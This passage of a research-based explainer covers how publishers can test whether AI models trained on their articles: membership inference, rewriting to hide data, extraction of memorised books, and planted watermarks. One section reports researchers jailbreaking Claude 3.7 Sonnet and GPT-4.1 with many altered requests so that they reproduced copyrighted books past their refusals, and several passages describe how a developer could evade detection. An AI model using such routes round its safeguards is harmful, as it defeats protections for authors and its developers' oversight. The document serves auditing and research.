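| SAGE-R rewrites | 0.52–0.55 | 1–6% | 0.63–0.73 | 18–60% |

Under LoRA, the tests were weak even when the model trained on the original texts, and rewriting removed most of what signal there was. On arXiv papers, the reference comparison detected 20.0% of the used texts when the model trained on the originals, 7.7% after rewriting with SAGE and 1.3% after rewriting with SAGE-R. The test is set to flag 1% of unused texts, so 1.3% is barely above its false positive rate.

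After full fine-tuning, much of the signal survived, but detecting it depended heavily on the choice of test. On general web pages, SAGE cut the power of the raw-loss test from 98.8% to 7.4%, while the reference comparison still caught 75.0% of the used pages. So if a company fine-tuned every weight of its model on rewritten articles, a publisher with a good reference model might still identify most of those articles. This is close to the best case for the publisher, because pretraining leaves much fainter traces even without rewriting.

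Some of the surviving signal may come from headings, citations and web links. SAGE did not rewrite these, so they were identical in the training data and the publisher's queries. SAGE-R removed them along with the names and numbers, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Ertan and colleagues conclude that such tests are insufficient on their own for copyright disputes, because rewriting can shift the scores enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable. This weakens negative results more than positive ones, because rewriting makes a test miss more of the texts that were used but does not raise its false positive rate. Estimating that rate still requires unused texts that match the articles, and these are as hard to find as before.

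Pooling results across many texts could recover some of the lost power, though Ertan and colleagues did not test whole collections. If a publisher compared 1,000 used articles with 1,000 matching unused texts, an AUC of 0.55, the best result for SAGE-R under LoRA, would have a p-value of about 0.00005. An AUC of 0.52, the worst, would have a p-value of about 0.06. But if the unused texts were slightly rougher drafts, a model trained on neither set could show gaps of this size.

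### What the company gives up

Rewriting is an attractive way to hide data only if the data stays useful. To check this, Ertan and colleagues wrote 325 questions about each kind of text and had three language models grade the answers out of 100. The model scored 47.8 on average before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 after SAGE and 49.1 after SAGE-R. They suggest that varied wording kept the model from relying too heavily on particular phrases, which could explain the higher score after SAGE.

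The evidence that SAGE-R preserves usefulness is weaker. On general web pages, the model trained on SAGE-R rewrites scored 45.2, and the model that had not trained on the pages scored 45.1. On Hacker News, the model trained on rewrites scored 39.3, below the 42.1 of the model that had not trained on that data. The instructions for writing the questions also discouraged reliance on names and exact values, which SAGE-R deletes, so these scores understate the loss for a company that wants its model to know facts such as who won an election and by how much.

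A company may also rewrite only part of its data. *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a method designed to protect private records used in fine-tuning. The developer trains the model briefly, uses the loss on each example to find the influential ones that are most likely to be detected, and replaces only those with paraphrases. An adjustable setting balances protection against usefulness. SOFT needs access to the model during training, which a company always has for its own model.

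Reports disagree on how well SOFT works. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SOFT lowered the AUC of two tests from 0.837 and 0.703 to about 0.494. When Ertan and colleagues examined SOFT's public code in January 2026, they found that it did not save the fine-tuned weights. The tests therefore ran on the original model, which gives an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of the fine-tuning data. If the window-based study relied on that code, its near-random result does not show that SOFT works. With the errors corrected, SOFT still weakened the tests, but less than SAGE did.

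### Guessing how the company rewrote the articles

The publisher can respond by rewriting its own queries. If the company trained on lyrical versions of the articles, its model should have a lower loss on other lyrical versions of the same articles than on lyrical versions of articles it never used. The publisher doesn't know which style the company chose, so Li and colleagues developed a search for it called Synthesis Data Reversion (SDR). The publisher needs its own articles, a set of reference texts that the company did not use, and a second language model to do the rewriting. The search looks for

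best prompt = the prompt p that maximises Sep(rewrites of the articles under p, rewrites of the reference texts under p)

where Sep is how well a standard test, such as raw loss, separates the two sets on the company's model.

The number of possible prompts is unlimited, so the first stage considers only 23 broad styles, which linguists call registers, such as news reports, interviews, recipes, legal terms and sermons. For each one, the second model rewrites a few articles and extracts a typical opening. The lyrical opening, for example, begins "In the heart of", followed by an abstract place where a tale unfolds. The search rewrites the first sentences of several articles to match each opening and has the company's model continue them. It then averages the probability the model gives to its most likely next token at each step. A model that trained on lyrical rewrites should continue a lyrical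 opening with more confidence than a legal one. The five registers with the highest averages get a full test. The second model rewrites every article and reference text in each of the five, and the search keeps the register that best separates the articles from the reference texts.

The second stage adds detail to the prompt. The company's model continues the first sentence of a rewritten article, and the second model compares this continuation with the rest of the rewrite. If the continuation has denser imagery, for example, the second model proposes adding "use vivid imagery" to the prompt. The search combines such suggestions into a new prompt, rewrites everything with it and accepts it only if the separation improves. By default it does this ten times.

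Li and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-6.9B, using 200 Wikipedia articles for each rewriting prompt. GPT-4o rewrote all of them, the model trained on half, and the other half served as reference texts. Averaged over prompts in all 23 registers, the search raised the AUC of raw loss from 63.7% to 76.6% and its power at a 5% false positive rate from 10.7% to 26.2%. For ten prompts written to fall outside the registers, such as those asking for a Facebook post or a business email, power rose from 9.2% to 22.9%.

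The search usually improved detection without finding the style the company had used. In one case, the company's prompt asked for a news report and the search chose a list of frequently asked questions, but the average AUC over five tests rose from 0.793 to 0.904. When the prompt asked for an academic article with invented citations, the search chose an interview and raised the AUC only from 0.525 to 0.546. So even after a successful search, the publisher could not tell a judge how the company had rewritten its articles.

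The method also worked, though less consistently, on other kinds of rewriting. When DeepSeek-v3 did the rewriting and the search used GPT-4o, the AUC of raw loss rose from 0.650 to 0.808. When people had reworded rude sentences politely, it rose from 0.687 to 0.751, but the AUC of another test fell from 0.649 to 0.566. On Hacker News, at a 5% false positive rate, the power of raw loss rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%.

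Even where the search helps, it gives only weak evidence that a company used any single article. At a false positive rate of 1%, raw loss detected 11.2% of the used articles for prompts in the 23 registers and 6.9% for other prompts. At the higher rate, a publisher that tested 1,000 articles, 100 of them used, would flag about 11 used articles and 9 unused ones. The model had also trained on only 100 rewritten articles, for 30 passes each, which no commercial developer would do with a news archive in pretraining.

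Li and colleagues say their method needs only black-box access, but its first stage and the loss-based tests both use token probabilities, which most commercial services withhold.

With access to the weights, the publisher could train the model instead of altering its articles. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) give the model the start of each text and reward continuations that resemble the real ending or one of several decoys from other texts. They expect this training to strengthen what the weights already hold, making texts the model has trained on easier to reconstruct. They also tested pairs of training text and checked text in which one was a paraphrase of the other. On Olympiad mathematics problems, which they divided at random into used and unused, paraphrasing lowered the AUC of the reference comparison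 from 70.3% to 60.1%, but that of their method only from 70.5% to 68.5%. They did not report power at low false positive rates. On AIME competition problems, paraphrasing made no difference to their method, but the used problems dated from 2021 to 2024 and the unused ones from 2025, so part of that score may reflect the age of the problems.

### Whether the search creates false evidence

Synthesis Data Reversion looks for the rewrite that makes the publisher's articles stand out most from the reference texts, then uses the same articles and reference texts to measure how much they stand out. Even if the company used none of the articles, the search would pick the rewrite that happened to give the strongest apparent evidence against it.

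A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the publisher has 100 articles and 100 reference texts, and the company used neither. By chance alone, the AUC for any one rewrite would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and would exceed 0.567 one time in twenty. The default search scores five registers and ten refined prompts, which makes 15 attempts. If they were independent, the probability that at least one would exceed 0.567 is

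1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

The attempts are not independent, because all 15 rewrites come from the same texts, so the real false positive rate would be between 5% and 54%. The publisher could not determine the exact rate.

Li and colleagues ran a negative control to check for this risk. They applied the search to arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, using a Pythia model that had not trained on these texts or any rewrite of them. After the search, all four tests gave AUCs between 0.44 and 0.50 on both sets of texts, so they concluded that the search does not produce false evidence.

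The control is reassuring but small. It covers only two collections, and it includes AUC and best-threshold accuracy but no false positive rate at a threshold fixed in advance. All eight AUCs were also below 0.5, which is odd because choosing the best of several chance results should push them slightly above 0.5. The search may have optimised a different measure from the one reported. To show a false positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a publisher would need to run about 300 full searches on collections not used in training, with no false alarms. Each search takes roughly eight hours and $10 of GPT-4o queries, so this is affordable. It would be much harder to find 300 collections that resemble the publisher's articles and that the company certainly did not use.

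The publisher could remove the bias from choosing the best result by running the search on half of its articles and reference texts, fixing the prompt, and calculating the p-value on the other half. Dataset inference already divides its texts this way. With a whole collection, the test would lose only a modest amount of statistical power. With 50 articles and 50 reference texts in the second half, an AUC of 0.65 would still have a p-value of about 0.005.

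Splitting the data does not help if the articles and reference texts differ for reasons other than training. Suppose the publisher uses its unpublished drafts as reference texts, and the drafts contain fewer quotations. A prompt that turns quotations into dialogue could make any model respond very differently to the two sets. The search would favour that prompt, and the difference would appear in the second half too. An ordinary test is also affected by existing differences, but the search selects rewrites that enlarge them. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing used and unused articles at random from the same pool, which a publisher with a fixed archive cannot do.

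### Wording and facts

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts. A newspaper that reports an election result cannot stop a rival from reporting the same result in different words. It can object if the rival copies its sentences, and sometimes if the rival follows its structure and choice of detail too closely.

The tests respond mostly to wording. When Ertan and colleagues deleted names, numbers and dates from the original texts but left the sentences otherwise unchanged, the average AUC after full fine-tuning fell only from 0.96–0.97 to 0.91–0.95. So if the error rate is sound, a high score on an article as published is mainly evidence about the publisher's phrasing, which is what its claim concerns. After a thorough rewrite, the score cannot distinguish whether a remaining signal comes from surviving phrases, copied headings, the order of the material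 or the facts themselves.

Ertan and colleagues argue that a copyright audit has to consider meaning, because copyright reaches beyond exact duplication. But a test that responds to meaning may also respond to other people's accounts of the same events. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* measured this with a Pythia model fine-tuned on news articles, using a version of LiRA with a threshold that should have flagged 1% of the articles not used in training. When the training data contained a syndicated near-copy of an unused article, the test flagged the unused article 99.7% of the time. When the training data instead contained paraphrases that shared almost no word sequences with the unused articles, a simpler loss test with a 5% false positive rate flagged 10% of those articles.

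The second result applies both to a company that rewrote an article to hide its use and to one that licensed somebody else's paraphrase of it. Their models trained on the same kind of text, so the test gives them the same score. After a single exposure, the test would usually miss the company that hid its use of the article. It would also wrongly flag the company with the licence about twice as often as the publisher had told the judge.

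Heavier training makes rewrites easier to detect, but it worsens this confusion. In the same study, after a GPT-2 model had trained on paraphrases for several passes, a test using the originals detected the paraphrased training data with an AUC of 0.89. These paraphrases followed the originals closely. A rival newspaper's independent report would share less with the publisher's article and should produce a weaker signal, though the study did not measure how much weaker.

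The study therefore recommends that testers state whether they are accusing a developer of using one particular text or some version of it, and make only the second claim if they cannot rule out near-copies. This weaker claim could still help a publisher if no lawful paraphrase was available to the developer, which is more plausible for an exclusive investigation than for a report on a football match.

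A publisher may also have a claim about the rewriting itself. To rewrite 10,000 articles, the company has to obtain them and feed them to a rewriting model, which involves copying the originals regardless of what the final model learns. Querying the final model cannot reveal this copying. The evidence would be in the company's own records, such as download logs, prompts sent to the rewriting model and the training files it produced.

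## Getting a model to reproduce long passages

If a company trains a model on articles as published, the model may memorise some of them well enough to write them out. The publisher can test for this using only the text answers that every commercial service returns, and it doesn't need to find matching articles that the company did not use.

### How unlikely a chance match is

A long exact match has far fewer innocent explanations than a low loss. Suppose a model that never trained on an article has two bits of surprise at each token, meaning that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter. The probability that it writes the next 50 tokens exactly as published is

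(1/4)⁵⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

Even if the publisher sent a billion prompts, the chance of a single match would be below 10⁻²¹. Ordinary training does little to change this. The gain that Banaei and colleagues measured from training on a single scientific paper makes an exact run of 50 tokens only about three times as likely. Loss-based tests are meant to detect increases of that size. When a model recites 50 tokens on request, the probability of that passage has risen by almost thirty orders of magnitude.

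The figure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ assumes that the model has never processed the passage in any form. If hundreds of websites quote the same paragraph, a model trained on those sites might give each token a probability of 0.98, and it would then write all 50 correctly 36% of the time. The judge needs the chance of a match without the publisher's copy, which can be far higher than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### The conditions for a valid match

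Zhang and colleagues, who reject loss-based tests as proof, accept extraction and give a rough bound on its error rate. Let P be the set of prompts that the publisher might use, and U the universe of plausible outputs, meaning all the texts of similar length that could reasonably follow those prompts. If these outputs are about equally likely beforehand, then

FPR ≲ size of P / size of U

With 1,000 prompts and 2¹⁰⁰ plausible outputs, the bound is about 2⁻⁹⁰. It holds up only under certain conditions:

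- The passage must be long, because each extra token multiplies the number of plausible alternatives. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.
- It must have high entropy, meaning that it is hard to guess. After "1 2 3 4", the only likely continuation is "5 6 7 8", so a match proves nothing.
- The prompt must be short or unrelated to the passage. A model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it trained on it, and a publisher that can adjust a long prompt has more ways to steer the answer.

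Zhang and colleagues give the example of a *New York Times* article about Russian bounties on soldiers in Afghanistan. Given the article's opening, ChatGPT continued with the published wording, although many other continuations would have made sense.

Nobody can count U, and some outputs are always more likely than others, so the bound is more useful for explaining the conditions than for measuring the error. Reviews and summaries elsewhere on the web are a smaller problem here than for tests based on loss, because a model can reproduce an article only if it was trained on copies or near-copies of its text.

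### Books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that developers used to train the Llama and Pythia models. Cooper and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens from a book and used its token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, equivalent to about 87% per token.

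The results below show the share of each book that lies in passages with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
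| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of the Harry Potter book and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Qwen covered 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*. These two books were exceptions. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, and only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable.

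To measure coverage, the tester must supply the 50 real tokens before each piece of text. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of the Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original on a scale where 1 is identical.

The first of two controls used books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one novel, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. That probability works out to about one bit of surprise per token, so two bits per token is too high an estimate for the most predictable passages.

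The second control used Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues still extracted four parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 had very likely trained on those words in other sources.

### Books in commercial products

Commercial services also have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four services in August and September 2025. They gave each service a short opening from a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers tried many altered versions of the request, a form of jailbreak.

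Their measure allows small differences in wording but counts only blocks with at least 100 matching words in the right order. A dash means they did not go beyond the opening.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
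| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
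| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The paper's headline figures for the first Harry Potter book are slightly higher, at 95.8%, 76.8%, 70.3% and 4.0%. Each figure comes from one run with settings tuned for that product, so the table does not rank the products by how much they memorised.

Small percentages can still be strong evidence. The 3.9% that GPT-4.1 reproduced is about 3,200 words, including one block of 821. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a single block of 9,070 words, in a run that cost $2.44. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the models trained on the passages they returned, except when a model returned nearly a whole book. A publisher should limit its claim in the same way. Neither experiment tested news articles, and most articles have far fewer copies online than a bestselling novel.

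### Passages missing from the training data

A model can sometimes complete a passage even if no exact copy was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For every training document, they checked whether a model given the first 25 tokens would write the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 of these 50-token passages. A new model trained on the same data without any exact copies of those passages still completed about 40% of them. When they instead removed every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with the passages, which was 31% of the training data, the resulting model still completed about 1%.

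The 40% is a share of passages that the first model had already completed, not a false positive rate. Many of these passages were formulaic, such as family-history pages that differ only in the surname. Under the strictest filter, more of the surviving passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication on another model, in which many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate. Text like this fails the high-entropy condition. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found near-copies in the original training data for every surviving passage that they looked up. They found no case in which the model had composed the passage without a close source or an obvious pattern.

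Their second experiment is more troubling for a publisher, because a company could use the same method deliberately. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, replacing tokens with random ones in some copies and switching letters between upper and lower case in others. They then fine-tuned small models on the damaged copies. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a text verbatim after training on copies with half the tokens replaced. So a company could truthfully report that a search of its training files found no copy of an article that its model can reproduce.

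A long match therefore shows that the training data contained the passage or enough closely related text to reconstruct it, but not that the data included the publisher's own copy. A company that damaged the copies itself has still used the article. A company has a different answer to the accusation if it trained on a syndicated version or if someone else put damaged copies in its data.

The publisher can narrow these possibilities by choosing long, distinctive passages and searching the web for other copies. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) searched for passages they had extracted from commercial models. About 90% of those longer than 150 words had no exact copy in two web collections totalling over 8 trillion tokens, while 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that the models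 trained on complete books. But they searched only for exact matches, and the retraining experiment shows that near-copies can be enough.

### How a company can suppress reproduction

Training a model to behave as an assistant hides much of what it has memorised. When Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write passages from summaries of the 81 books, the longest run it copied was 26 words. In their tests, extraction was high from the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B and close to the baseline from the assistant version, but fine-tuning the assistant version on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the memorised text from other authors' books. Refusals can also be inconsistent. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but it sometimes granted a request that it had refused earlier. The researchers recovered more text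 by starting again at each chapter.

An output filter checks answers before the user sees them. During some early runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned empty answers with a link to Google's explanation of its guard against reciting copyrighted material. A company could also pass every answer through a paraphraser. If the paraphraser changed one word in ten at random, a 37-word passage would stay intact only 2% of the time. The measure that Ahmed and colleagues used would still detect the copying after such light editing, because it joins matching runs separated by one or two changed words, but it would miss sentences rewritten from scratch.

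Removing duplicates before training also reduces memorisation. But models can reconstruct passages from near-copies, so if a company removes only exact duplicates, the publisher can still obtain some of its evidence.

A company can also try to make a finished model forget a text, which researchers call unlearning. Many methods train the model to give the text a lower probability, and *TULIP* (2026) warns that this can change a model's output without removing what it has learned. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested one such method on models fine-tuned on stories in English and Dutch. Their output went from nearly identical to the stories to much less similar, but some similarity remained. Even perfect unlearning, which would be equivalent to retraining without the text, might not stop a model from completing it, as the 40% result shows. A recited passage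 therefore does not prove that a company failed to unlearn it.

Researchers disagree about how much text fine-tuning can recover. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report recovering up to 85–90% of a book, counting every run of five or more words, in any of 100 answers per excerpt, that matched text anywhere in the book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words are too few to rule out coincidence and that detailed summaries can leak the book's wording. For a book of 300 excerpts, the procedure generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains.

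The paper's breakdown supports the objection. When the fine-tuning used a different author, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of a book, were in runs of 50 or more. Some books are clear exceptions. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of that length. Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared their test books with answers written for unrelated books and found far fewer matches. This estimates coincidence but not leakage through the summaries, because those answers came from summaries of other books. Repeating the test with summaries of a book published after the models' training would check for both.

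### What a failed attempt shows

Ahmed and colleagues tried to get the four models to reproduce a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of them to have trained on it, and could not get past the opening with any model. The same happened with *The Duchess War*, an older novel that is in Books3 and that they suspected the companies had used. A failed attempt therefore does not show whether the company never used the book or its model did not memorise it.

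Prompt length also matters. Cooper and colleagues covered about 12.5% of *Beloved* on Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4% on every Llama model in their main tests, although Meta had trained those models on Books3.

Suppose extraction succeeds for one in five of the books a company used and for none of the books it did not use. If a book had a 50% chance of having been used before the attempt, a failure lowers that chance only to 44%. Extraction would probably succeed much less often for a news article that appeared on one website, so a failure would change the odds even less.

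## Planting random strings and invented facts in the data

A publisher can't alter articles that a company has already collected, but it can add text to the ones it has yet to publish. Choosing that text at random avoids the weakness of the loss-based tests, which is that the publisher has to guess how a model not trained on its articles would score them. The drawback is that the company may find the text and delete it.

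### Why a random draw fixes the error rate

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news provider that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. Suppose the publisher draws 456-844-200 for one article, out of N = 10⁹ possibilities. Once the company has released its model, the publisher obtains the model's loss on every possible identifier and sorts them from lowest to highest. It accuses the company if 456-844-200 is among the first k. Then

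FPR ≤ k / N

Any model whose training had no connection with the draw puts the identifiers in some order, and at most k of them can occupy the first k places. The publisher was equally likely to draw any of the N identifiers, so the chance that it drew one of those k is at most k/N. This limit holds for every model the company could have trained without the article, so it also holds on average over all of them. The publisher doesn't have to retrain anything or know what else was in the training data.

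A model that was not trained on the publisher's data may still, by chance, give 456-844-200 an unusually low loss. The publisher would then make a false accusation, but because it chose the number at random, it had only a one in a billion chance of choosing that one.

For a false positive rate of 1%, k can be as high as ten million. Scoring a billion identifiers is impractical, so the publisher can compare the real one with a random sample of the others. If the real identifier has a lower loss than all 999 alternatives in a sample, the p-value is 1/1,000.

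The bound depends on the identifier being drawn at random and not influencing other texts that the company might collect. Ordinary articles fail both conditions. A publisher that numbered its articles in sequence would break the first condition, because a model trained on last year's articles could predict this year's numbers. If readers can see the identifier, other sites may copy it, which breaks the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest putting a random string in the page's code with an instruction not to display it, so that in practice only crawlers collect it.

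While both conditions hold, the company's changes can reduce the test's power but cannot raise its false positive rate above k/N. The test easily loses power because a string that occurs once has almost no detectable effect on the model. Researchers have therefore planted the same item many times, which also makes it easier to find.

### Random strings and copyright traps

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, append one random string to every document in a collection. They compare the model's average loss on that string with its loss on new random strings, and express the gap in standard deviations. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the gap grew as they marked more documents but levelled off at about 200. Longer strings gave a clearer result, because averaging over more tokens reduces the variation in loss among the unused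 strings.

They also tested the idea on a large model without planting anything. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, contains many hashes, random-looking codes that programmers use to identify files. Its pages were in the public training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, so Wei and colleagues treated the hashes as if someone had planted them. They estimate that a hash needs about 90 occurrences for reliable detection at a 5% false positive rate. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only after more than 100. Two long hashes left weak traces despite many occurrences, because the repeats were all in the same document. A publisher that plants a string would therefore do better to spread the copies across many articles.

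A string of random characters stands out in a news archive, so a developer who searches for it will find it. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which readers do not notice. This worked about as well as a random string of 20 characters, but when several rights holders marked the same training data this way, their marks weakened one another. Both tests need token probabilities. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can remove either mark, and they did not test whether the marks survive fine-tuning.

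In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues used text that reads more like language. The term "copyright traps" comes from mapmakers who added fictitious streets to catch people copying their maps. Meeus and colleagues had Llama 2 generate sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They inserted one sequence into each of several thousand public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

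On books without traps, two existing tests barely beat guessing, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. Hiding a 100-token trap 1,000 times in a book raised the AUC to 0.748. With 100 repeats it was 0.639, and a 25-token trap reached only 0.557 even with 1,000 repeats. The only setting that worked fairly well therefore added 100,000 tokens of hidden text to a book, about the length of the average book in the collection (98,000 tokens).

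Hidden text is easier to include in a website than in a printed novel. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a common crawler collected it. Removing duplicate documents, as most developers do, leaves the traps in place, but removing repeated passages deletes them. To avoid this, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes planting altered versions of one reference trap and querying the model with the reference.

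Zhang and colleagues point out that Meeus and colleagues do not show how to bound the false positive rate. A publisher could get a bound with little extra work by generating 100 traps, publishing one at random and ranking it against the other 99.

### Invisible characters that prompt a reply

Li, Ghozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, designed a mark that readers cannot see and that can be detected from a model's text answers alone. They build each 32-character mark from four Unicode characters that have no width. The first 20 characters are the cue and the last 12 are the reply. They scatter most of the cue between the words in the first half of each document, and the rest of the cue and the reply in the second half. A model fine-tuned on enough of these documents tends to produce the reply after text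 that contains the cue.

To test a model, the publisher sends it the first half of a marked article and the second half up to the end of the cue. The publisher then deletes every visible character from the model's output and checks whether the remaining invisible characters contain the planted reply.

The rank test limits the false positive rate. A trusted third party issues 100 marks, and the publisher picks one at random to publish, leaving the other 99 unused. Before publishing, it records a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes its choice without revealing it, so that it can't later switch to a mark that scores better. To run the test, it prepares the same prompts with each of the 100 marks and counts how many articles get the matching reply from the system. If the published mark gets the most matching replies, the false positive rate is at most 1%.

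Li, Ghozzi and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on 1,000 blog posts or poems, some of which were marked. The table shows how often a single prompt produced the reply.

| Marked documents | Llama 2, blogs | Mistral, blogs | Llama 2, poems | Mistral, poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74.7% | 14.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 88.5% | 30.0% | 71.5% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 94.0% | 58.8% | 81.2% | 13.2% |

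The number of marked documents mattered more than their share of the data. When the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 to 15,000 blog posts, the average number of marked posts for which Mistral gave the reply fell only from 29.4 to 22.6 out of 50.

They ran the full ranking four times, once for each combination of model and kind of text. The published mark came first every time, drawing replies for 13 to 33 documents, while the 99 unused marks drew none in 18,810 prompts. Their paper calls this perfect detection with no false positives. But four rankings are few, and a publisher can still give a judge only the 1% bound. To guarantee 0.1%, the publisher would need 999 unused marks and ten times as many queries.

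A developer can remove the mark by deleting all zero-width characters with one line of code. Converting a PDF to plain text may delete them by accident, and paraphrasing removes them too. Li, Ghozzi and colleagues discuss these changes but did not test them. In slides for a 2026 machine learning conference, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) place deliberate removal outside the scope of the method and state that it reduces detection but leaves the false positive guarantee intact. The guarantee does hold, because a model trained on cleaned text has no connection with the publisher's draw.

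A company that trained on the marks could also strip invisible characters from its answers. In informal trials by Li, Ghozzi and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers contained invisible characters when the prompt included some, so OpenAI was not removing them all at the time. The experiments covered only LoRA fine-tuning, and marks in a few dozen documents would probably leave a much weaker trace in pretraining.

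### Invented facts

Rewriting training data usually removes odd strings but keeps the facts. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore plant invented facts. One example is a dish called Heritage Pie. For each of its four attributes (country, protein, vegetable and fruit), a language model listed 50 plausible options, and the researchers drew one at random. The pie came from Argentina and contained pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents about it.

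If token probabilities are available, the tester compares the model's loss on the planted statement about Heritage Pie with its loss on 1,000 versions that name other countries and ingredients. Otherwise, the tester asks the model where Heritage Pie comes from.

In models with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the mark became statistically significant once the researchers had planted 256 documents. Varying the wording weakened the mark slightly when there were few documents, but with more documents all the versions were similarly strong. This suggests the mark would survive a company's paraphrasing, though Cui and colleagues did not test this by rewriting the planted documents. A rewrite like SAGE-R, which replaces names with placeholders, would delete the pie.

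Cui and colleagues also compared how well three kinds of mark escape filters, using a sample of 10 million tokens of web text and other documents.

| Filter | Random strings of 10 characters | Identical passages of 100 tokens | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes runs of 50 tokens that recur across documents | Missed them | Removed about half | Missed them |
| Removes documents that are nearly the same | Missed them | Missed them | Missed them |
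| Looks for phrases with an unusual frequency or loss | Found them | Found them | Missed them |

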